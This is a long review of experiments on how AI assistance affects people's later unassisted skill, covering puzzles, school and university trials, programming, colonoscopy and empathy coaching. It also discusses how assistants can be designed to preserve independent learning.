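A trial can record what people do while they have the tool as well as how they score afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults put six objects in order using logical clues. Everyone solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help available, then alone again. The help came from a simple simulation, not a language model. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

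Wu and colleagues scored people by the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66 and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the 0.63 difference between the cheap-help group and the group without AI was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. In the final phase all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the group without AI.

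Wu and colleagues also tested how well assisted performance predicts later ability. They fitted one equation to everyone, predicting each person's final unassisted score from their score in the middle phase. On average, the equation overestimated the final scores of people who had asked for help by 0.22 objects per minute and underestimated everyone else's by 0.15. A teacher who ranked these people by their work in the middle phase would have overrated the ones who used the helper. The size of these errors applies only to this puzzle, but their direction is probably general, since an assisted score includes the tool's contribution and the later score does not.

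Wu and colleagues calculated a solo share, the fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spends working before first asking for help, averaged over all the puzzles in the middle phase. Someone who takes 100 seconds and asks after 60 has a solo share of 0.6 for that puzzle, and someone who never asks has a solo share of 1. After adjustment for ability at the start, people with a higher solo share improved more. One extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. The number of requests had no detectable association with improvement, so a person who asks for help often but late may learn as much as one who seldom asks.

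However, the association is barely distinguishable from zero, and people chose their own solo share. The measure is also crude, because it counts 60 seconds of daydreaming as independent work but excludes any hard thinking someone does about a hint after receiving it.

A companion experiment with 132 people had similar limits. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) paired people who had used AI help heavily with people who had started at the same level and used none. In the final phase, the heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did about as well as their matches. The pairing accounted for ability at the start but not for motivation, which could explain both the heavy use and the weaker final results.

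### What usage records can add

A trial is often impossible because everyone already has the tool or because withholding it would be wrong. A company may still have records of millions of conversations. Fan argues that these records show what people ask for, how they interact and what they get, but not K₀ or K₁. If Ruth and an experienced engineer both ask for the volume of a cone, their conversations may be identical, even though only Ruth is missing practice she needs.

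The records also come mostly from skilled work. In Anthropic's data, occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree had an average AI exposure of 12–13%, compared with less than 1% for occupations that require little preparation. Companies can observe people using the expertise they have, but not whether new people are acquiring it, a problem Fan calls the stock–formation gap.

Anthropic also sorted the student conversations mentioned earlier, about 47% of which were "direct", by the kind of thinking the student handed over. Creating something new accounted for 39.8% and analysing for 30.2%, far more than simpler work such as recalling facts. That is a reason to test these students on creating and analysing, but it doesn't show that they are getting worse at either. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from an 18-day period and that computer science students were overrepresented,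 making up 38.6% of the users compared with 5.4% of US students.

Usage records can help an evaluator decide whom to test and on what. Useful proxies include the share of messages that ask for an answer, how long people work before first asking for one, and whether they submit an attempt of their own. If the share of messages asking for answers rises month after month among trainees, a manager has good reason to run an unassisted test. Somebody must first check by hand how the messages were classified. Fan tried to classify 2,644 descriptions of job tasks by their opening verbs and found that the method agreed only moderately with human readers, who agreed well with one another.

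Conversation records are much more informative when they are linked to each user's unassisted test scores. Fan proposes a study that would link them for students who consent. It would record who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting in each exchange, then test the students immediately, after a delay and on new problems. Fan expects effects of d = 0.1 to 0.2, so the study would need a sample in the thousands. Researchers, not the teachers who give the grades, would hold the data. The results would still be correlations unless the company randomly varied something, such as whether the assistant offers a hint or an answer by default.

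Some products already include tests of what users can do unaided. Fan cites an adaptive-learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. A company without built-in tests can sometimes use a staged rollout. For example, it could compare offices that got the assistant in March with offices that got it in September, testing both without the assistant.

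*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's largest study of harm in real conversations, shows how much conversation records can reveal about dependence without testing users. An AI model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on several scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for reliance and dependency, "moderate" means the user has difficulty functioning without the AI, and "severe" means the user cannot function without it. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,500 conversations were severe on this scale. In the more serious conversations, people consulted the chatbot compulsively, worried about message limits, and dismissed help from family or therapists.

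These are signs of distress and of reduced willingness to act alone. They are worth looking for, but they are weak evidence of lost skills. The researchers screened out purely technical conversations before rating the rest, so Leila's would probably not have been rated. They also state that losing a skill does not count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. The rate also counts conversations rather than people, so a dependent user who talks to the chatbot fifty times a week could count fifty times. A dependent user who never mentions the problem would not be counted.

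Anthropic also tracks behaviours in conversations that it takes to represent "AI fluency", or skill in using AI. These behaviours are close to a measure of how well people perform with AI's help, so a person could become more fluent while getting worse at the underlying task.

### Common errors

Without a baseline, evaluators can easily blame the tool for differences that existed before people used it. In the companion puzzle experiment, when each request revealed three objects, people who started out weaker asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger people. Anyone who compared heavy and light users only at the end would have found the heavy users worse, even if the help had not harmed them. A baseline can also mislead if it is easier than the later test. Liu and colleagues' answer-seekers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest, but this does not show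 that they got worse at fractions, because the pretest had only one-step problems and most of the test problems had more steps.

Testing users only on the day they lose the tool can underestimate or overestimate their ability. Someone who has just lost access to a chatbot may do badly because she is annoyed or out of practice at starting alone, and may be back to normal by the next morning. But someone who has just read ten good solutions may remember enough to pass a test that she would fail a week later.

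Perhaps the easiest mistake is to conclude that people have lost ability because they do worse without the tool than with it. In the fact-checking study that Trattner describes, the people who saw the AI's verdict first judged 88.6% of claims correctly with its help and 69.2% without it. This 19-point drop doesn't show that anyone lost ability, because removing a helpful tool lowers accuracy anyway, and a more helpful tool would produce a larger drop. Some of the drop may also be due to fatigue, since the assisted claims always came first.

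Finally, many evaluations ask users whether the tool helped them learn, but users can misjudge this. Among people who received three-object help, the weaker ones were more likely than the stronger ones to believe that they had found a strategy for the puzzles (an average rating of 4.37 against 4.04), even though they placed fewer objects per minute in the final test (2.63 against 5.19). Without AI, weaker and stronger people had rated themselves about the same. Ratings of real conversations have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the advice and regretted it, but stayed high when people had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed.

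## What trials found in schools, programming and medicine

Some trials have found that people learn less when they practise with AI, and others that they learn more. The trials differed in what the tools did, how much time people had, and what reasons they had to learn. Anyone predicting how a similar tool will affect learning needs those details as well as the results.

### Schools and universities

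*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for pupils to practise maths at a large high school in Turkey. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

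Fan reports that pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group on practice problems but 17% lower on the later exam, which they took without AI. These are relative figures, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from that group's.

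Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and that the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. But GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without detectably improving exam scores, so a school that bought it should expect much better homework and about the same exam results.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial with a much longer delay before testing. Barcaui gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and he told the other half not to use AI. He gave them a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions 45 days later. The 43 ChatGPT users who took it averaged 57.5%, and the 42 students from the other group averaged 68.5% (d = 0.68).

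The ChatGPT users had also prepared for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so some of the loss probably came from studying less. But students chose when to stop, so the adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of study time from the effect of using ChatGPT. Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he didn't test anyone just after the talks, so those students may have learned less in the first place. He also didn't check whether the comparison group avoided AI. If some of them used it, the true gap could be larger.

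Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes in a supervised computer room to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which rooms allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those rooms used it. All the students then took a five-question test, and about a week later they returned for a ten-question test and another essay, all without AI.

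On the first test, students without AI averaged 56.3%, and access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the AI group's advantage was 3.9 points over the other group's average of 50.0%, or 0.21 standard deviations. Graders also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Neither delayed result is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essays), but both favor the AI group.

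The immediate result may be somewhat inflated, because more students in the AI rooms broke the rules during the first test. Excluding students who admitted this reduced the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. The delayed result is less precise but probably more trustworthy, because nobody broke the rules a week later. Either way, the benefit was much smaller than students imagined. Those who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points to their later score.

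Differences in study time may partly explain why these trials conflict. At Middlebury, both groups worked for about as long, but those with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. In Brazil, the ChatGPT users stopped early. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they started using AI. Contractor and Reyes add that exam scores fell mainly among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other pupils did equally well in exams. However, that study was not randomised, and the Turkish pupils did worse with GPT Base even in sessions of fixed length.

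The students' reasons for learning differed too. Contractor and Reyes told students at the start that they would have to show what they had learned, and correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery. Barcaui's students were preparing an ungraded talk. A student who expects a test has more reason to ask a chatbot for an explanation. Of the students with AI access at Middlebury, 56% asked for explanations and 29% had it draft text.

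### Programming and other skilled work

Shen and Tamkin (2026) report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that programmers given an AI assistant fell furthest behind those without one at finding faults in code, the ability that Leila needs. They recruited 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding faults.

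Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was d = 0.74, but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.3.

The AI group gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. They all completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

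From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
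| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI. This doesn't mean that Leila could avoid the loss just by asking about concepts, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to find faults were the slowest as well as the lowest scoring, as one would expect if they were struggling anyway. With only two to seven people in each row, one or two unusual programmers could also change an average considerably.

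A firm repeating this trial should record people's screens to check whether those told not to use AI comply. In an early pilot, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in a second pilot despite explicit warnings. The firm's tool will probably also be more powerful than the trial's, which was a chat window running GPT-4o. Current coding agents can write and test whole programs from a short instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, since users need to think less about what to ask, but they did not test one.

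Results from other kinds of work are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which a drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. This fits the distinction between formed and forming abilities, since a senior lawyer can probably judge a draft well enough to learn from it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing the tool. Trattner describes an experiment on a changing decision task in which AI helped people while they had it, but the researchers detected neither a loss nor a gain afterwards.

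### Medicine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

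A before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things may have changed over the same months. The patients may have been younger or healthier, or the centres busier. Staff may also have tended to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas. The patients examined without it would then have had fewer to find, and the rate would have dropped even if the doctors were as skilled as before. A staged rollout in random order would rule out many of these explanations.

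In a trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI detection, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

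| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the doctors lost access to AI, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before they had it, so the trial detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain. A moderate loss is still possible. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the less experienced doctors, the "after" phase came on average about 17 months later than the "before" phase, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the "after" phase.

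The Norwegian records show how much the mix of patients could affect the Polish result. Doctors found a polyp in 56% of patients under surveillance after earlier polyps or cancer, compared with 30% of those who came because of symptoms. At those rates, lowering the overall rate by six points would require about 22% of all patients to shift from the surveillance group to the symptom group. That would be a large change within a few months, and the Polish fall also remained after statistical adjustment, so a change in the mix of patients is unlikely to explain all of it.

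The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the system. Even then, doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day could perform worse during an outage of a few hours.

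There is some evidence that AI can help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better on quality measures in their later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

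### A skill that AI coaching improved

An AI tool can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment afterwards. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 US adults to comfort someone by text message. A language model played a person who had, for example, lost a job or a relative. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. After each of the first two, some got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short instructional videos, some got both, and a control group got neither.

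Kumar and colleagues scored the conversations on six behaviours. Three raised the score, such as asking the person to say more, and three lowered it, such as giving unwanted advice. Compared with the control group, the AI coach improved scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the two together by 1.26. People rarely copied the coach's suggestions, as only 1.3% of the conversations that followed its feedback contained a complete phrase it had recommended.

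This is a large effect, but the test conditions favoured finding one. Participants had their last conversation in the same session as the coaching, so the researchers did not test whether they were any better at comforting a friend the following week. The coach also taught the same behaviours that the researchers scored. A language model was both the conversation partner and the judge, though human raters tended to prefer the conversations it scored higher. An improvement of 0.98 standard deviations corresponds to an observer choosing the later conversation about two thirds of the time.

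The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the coached group got detailed personal feedback and the control group got none. A human coach might have done as well or better, but the AI coach can give such feedback to hundreds of people at once.

### Average effects

On average, AI seems to improve scores on later unassisted tests. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. This average is a weak guide to the effect of a particular product, because many researchers have tested customised tutors rather than the chatbots that most students use. Some have also compared AI with strong alternatives such as active teaching, and others with whatever students would normally do.

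In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies and finds an average learning effect of 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The true average could be anything from a small loss to a moderate gain. Results varied widely between studies. Some students had AI during the test, which could make AI look better for learning than it is.

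Many of the individual studies are also too small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power. Small studies give erratic results, and if journals mainly publish the striking ones, the published average will be too high. In maths, Fan reports an average effect of 0.42 from a continually updated meta-analysis, along with a warning of substantial publication bias. The newer version, *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), finds weak evidence against such bias, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 27% for someone who started with even odds.

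*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) looked for features of studies that predict larger effects. Subject, length of use, type of task and model version (ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4) made no significant difference, but the studies were small enough that real differences could have gone undetected. The comparison of models is also of limited use now, since current models can complete far more of a student's work than either version could.

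### Whether results depend on who does the thinking

The leading explanation for the conflicting results is that people learn only when they do the mental work themselves, instead of having the AI do it. GPT Base could solve a pupil's problem outright, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant could write all the code, whereas Kumar and colleagues' participants had to write every message themselves. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments also fit this explanation, since people who mainly got answers did worse afterwards than those who got hints.

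The best tests come from experiments that randomly steer some learners towards doing more of the work with the same AI tool. Contractor and Reyes found six:

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores |
|---|---|
| A tutor that withholds answers (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 standard deviations |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
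| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that supports learners in stages | No detectable difference |
| Written guidance on using AI, in another experiment | Fewer pasted questions but no higher exam scores |

Four of the six trials support the explanation. The trial in the last row fits it least well, because the guidance changed what students typed but their exam scores did not improve. Perhaps they stopped pasting in questions but didn't think any harder.

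The results at Middlebury also suggest that it matters which work people hand over. Contractor and Reyes sorted the AI users by reading their conversations. Students who only had AI do the work for them wrote essays 1.50 standard deviations better in the first session, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had AI. This group had only about seven students. A larger group had AI write some of their text and also asked it to explain things. On the first test, this mixed group did at least as well as those who used AI only to learn, gaining 0.58 standard deviations compared with 0.34. Both groups spent similar time reading and searching, while those who only delegated spent about a third less.

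If that pattern is real, handing over the writing did little harm to students who kept doing the reading, because the test measured knowledge of the topic. The harm would presumably have been greater on a test of writing. To predict a new tool's effect, an evaluator should therefore find out which part of the task builds the ability in question and whether users will still do that part when they have the tool.

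Even these six experiments randomised instructions, prompts and requirements, not thinking itself, and such changes can affect more than thinking. GPT Tutor, for example, withheld answers but also gave pupils material from their teachers that GPT Base lacked, and either difference could have prevented the loss. Requiring students to take notes comes closer to randomising thinking, but they can copy notes without thinking about them.

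Another approach is to keep the tool the same and change how much people want to use it. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a higher price for help cut the average number of requests per person from 6.67 to 3.33. The group charged the higher price improved slightly more, but each group had only about 40 people. A larger experiment with a real chatbot and a delayed test would test the explanation much better.

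## Designing assistance that leaves users able to work alone

If people learn by doing the mental work themselves, a designer who wants Leila to become good at spotting double charges has to leave that work to her. The designer can do this by choosing what help the assistant gives by default, when it gives that help, what it asks her to do first, what it tells her about her habits, and how it reduces its help as she improves. Researchers have mostly tested these choices one at a time, and they have hardly tested some of them.

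### What the tool gives by default

A chatbot without special instructions tends to give the whole solution. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing Against Deskilling* that the model behind their fractions assistant did this even when nobody had asked for it. They instructed the assistant to give the least help that would answer the question, which usually meant explaining the method or naming the next step. If the user explicitly asked for the answer, the assistant had to give it immediately.

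A stricter design refuses to give the answer at all. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial worked this way and largely prevented the loss that pupils suffered with an ordinary chatbot. But Contractor and Reyes describe a programming trial in which a restricted tutor called Iris had no visible advantage over ChatGPT. Students who used either one did better on the exercise than students without AI, but learned no more (the differences in learning were −0.07 standard deviations for Iris and −0.01 for ChatGPT).

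Some evidence suggests that making people ask for the answer is enough to leave them able to work alone. Only 39% of the people who had Maier and colleagues' assistant without any extra features ever asked for a complete answer. The group later solved 62% of the test problems, against 65% for people who had practised alone. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse than practising alone to 5 points better, so a real loss is still possible. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, most of the chatbot group mainly got answers, and the group did worse than the controls. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask made the difference. It may have, but they also warned people that the test would be without AI and showed everyone the correct solution after each practice problem.

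Instructions like these often fail because the model doesn't follow them. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) tested chatbots with three teaching strategies, and judges found that ChatGPT gave an immediate solution in 21% of cases and a partial one in another 33%. A designer should therefore test the instructions before release. Maier and colleagues wrote 55 sample messages like those they expected from users and revised the instructions until the assistant handled all 55 correctly three times in a row.

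It also helps to make asking for feedback or an explanation as easy as asking for the answer. Maier and colleagues suggest putting buttons such as "Check my attempt" and "Explain this step" next to an exercise. Without them, a student who is stuck and can't think what to type may just ask for the answer.

### When help arrives and what the user does first

Many coding assistants suggest the next lines as the programmer types, so Leila may see a solution before she has thought about the problem. The assistant could instead wait until she asks or has tried. There is little direct evidence on timing. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, asking later was only correlated with a slight advantage. Leila could also wait out a compulsory delay without trying the problem. Asking her to write something first is probably better, because the assistant can respond to what she writes.

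A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think it through. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. As *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts, people who had to think about the advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Users often found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

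Later work has found that too much friction can overload people, worsen their performance or make them distrust the tool. Maier and colleagues cite research on language models in which adding friction led people to accept bad advice less often, but getting them to rely on the AI only when it was right proved much harder. Most of these experiments also measured the decisions people made with AI, not how they performed without it.

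The kind of response a tool prompts from users also matters. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, ran a semester-long trial with 329 students on a design and programming course. The students wrote practice questions and were randomly assigned one of three kinds of AI feedback on their drafts: directive feedback, which told them what to change; only prompts to reflect, such as "how might…" or "what if…"; or a mixture of the two.

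| Feedback | Drafts revised | Average quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Reflective prompts only | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Mixed | 27.5% | 3.75 |

Students who got only reflective prompts revised significantly less often than either of the other groups. Those groups, which got directive or mixed feedback, did not differ significantly from each other, and there were no significant differences in quality. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students may have thought about the prompts and decided their draft was fine, while others may not have known how to turn a question into a change. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test what students could do without AI afterwards. Designers shouldn't assume that questions alone will get a novice to act, because a question like "What could go wrong here?" gives little help to someone who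 has never seen a connection drop in the middle of a payment.

Making the thinking step optional may mean that almost nobody does it. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), 13,037 students used one of three versions of a feedback system. With plain AI comments, the estimated chance that a student took up the feedback was 14.1%. When students could choose to start a conversation with an AI, it was 0.1%. When the system had them choose suggestions, judge whether each was relevant and then discuss their choices, it was 26.2%, and the submitted work was also better. Different cohorts used each version, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, 0.1% is low enough that designers should build the step into the task. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Ravi and colleagues)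 describes a biology practice exam that does this by asking students to explain their answers.

### What the tool tells users about their habits

A tool can show people how they have been using it instead of restricting help. Maier and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by randomly dividing 704 UK adults into five groups. One group practised fractions without AI. The other four had the assistant described above, but differed in whether they got feedback on their use of it and whether they earned more points for asking for less help, with one group for each combination. The researchers could estimate the effect of the feedback by comparing the two groups that got it with the two that didn't, and do the same for the points.

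Everyone did ten practice problems, then six test problems without AI. The feedback appeared after each practice problem, once the person had seen the correct solution. Using the record of what the person had asked for, a language model wrote the feedback under three headings: "How you used the assistant", "What that meant for your practice" and "Something to notice". A bar beside it ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

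Someone who had asked for the full solution might read that the assistant had worked it out, so she had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. The note might end with a question about whether she could have named the first step herself. Maier and colleagues did not let the model give advice, praise or blame, because they wanted to find out what people would choose once they could see their own habits. A note telling people to ask for less would have measured whether they did as they were told.

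| Group | People | Practice problems with an answer request | Practice problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and points reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points reward | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

The feedback reduced answer requests (odds ratio 0.47) and improved test performance (odds ratio 1.51). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the number by which the feedback multiplies those odds. Suppose that without the feedback, Ruth would ask for the answer to 20 problems out of 100 and solve 60 test problems out of 100. Her odds of asking are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.47 gives about 0.12, or between 10 and 11 problems out of 100.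 Her odds of solving a test problem are 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.51 gives about 2.27, or 69 problems out of 100.

Those ratios apply to someone like Ruth, whose behaviour has room to change. The group averages changed less, partly because most people never asked for an answer and so couldn't ask for fewer. On average, feedback cut answer requests by about 5 percentage points and raised test scores by about 5.

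The result is promising but uncertain. Maier and colleagues planned one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and reach significance more easily. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for answer requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test performance, where a ratio of 1 means no effect. People took the test straight after practising, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last a week. The two feedback groups scored about the same as the people who practised without AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss in performance.

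The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one answer with feedback (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). But after asking for the answer to one problem, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

A note after every problem would soon become tiresome in a tool people use all day. Maier and colleagues suggest that a general assistant could instead comment when it detects a pattern. For example, it might tell a student that it has just solved her fifth integral of the same type that week and made the hardest choice each time, and that she could practise that step.

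### Charging for help

The points reward gave people 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points weren't worth money. Maier and colleagues detected no effect of the reward on answer requests (odds ratio 0.66, interval 0.31 to 1.40) or on test performance (0.76, interval 0.50 to 1.18).

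The reward did change behaviour, though not in the way a teacher would want. People who had the reward but no feedback sought help on 77% as many problems as people with the assistant alone. They also seemed to ask for fewer hints, even though hints did not reduce the reward, but that difference was not quite significant. Some people found ways to get help and still earn points. One asked for a push in the right direction to "easily earn 5 points", and another used the assistant as a calculator to multiply 18 by 21 and then simplify 140/378.

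In the logic-puzzle study, a higher price also reduced requests for help without clearly improving learning. Charging real money would probably be worse, since the people who need the most help would pay the most. Asking for a little extra effort is easier to defend. Maier and colleagues cite research in which people used reminders less when setting one took slightly more physical effort, so requiring one extra click before showing the full solution may be enough to make someone consider a hint.

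### Reducing help as skill grows

Fading means giving a beginner a lot of help and withdrawing it as she improves. It follows from the idea that desirable difficulties help only learners who know enough to overcome them. The evidence for fading in chatbots is much weaker than the argument for it. The trials by Bastani, Liu, Maier, and Shen and Tamkin all kept the same help available throughout practice, so they don't show how quickly to reduce it.

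The tool should use Leila's unassisted performance to decide when to reduce help, since her good assisted work may be due to the tool. It also needs enough tests to make a lucky pass unlikely. Suppose it reduces help after four correct unassisted answers in a row. Someone who can solve only half the problems has about a 6% chance of getting any given four right (0.5⁴), while someone who can solve 90% has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). If the tool required only two correct answers in a row, the weaker person would have a 25% chance of passing on any given two.

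Fading can also fail if the tool only ever reduces its help. Leila may need the hints again after three months' leave, so the tool should restore them when her unassisted results fall.

### The study modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The three best-known assistants now have modes meant to teach. ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, asks guiding questions and works through material in steps. At launch it was the ordinary model given written instructions, and OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* warned that it would behave inconsistently. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Gemini's Guided Learning as explaining concepts gradually and checking understanding with short prompts. The Decoder reported in 2025 that Claude's Learning Mode asks follow-up questions and encourages students to reflect. In a 2026 comparison, the software company Glasp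 found that only ChatGPT's mode had a unified record of a student's progress.

The biggest recent change is that some teenagers now get study mode without asking for it. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that a version launched in August steers teenagers towards working through their assignments. OpenAI says that when a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a reminder can redirect them to study mode, and that parents or teenagers can set Study Hours during which the mode is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, this version applies automatically to accounts identified as under 18, and flashcards and quizzes were added in October. Few students started the optional conversations in Alsaiari and colleagues' study, so a default of this kind could matter more than any improvement to the questions.

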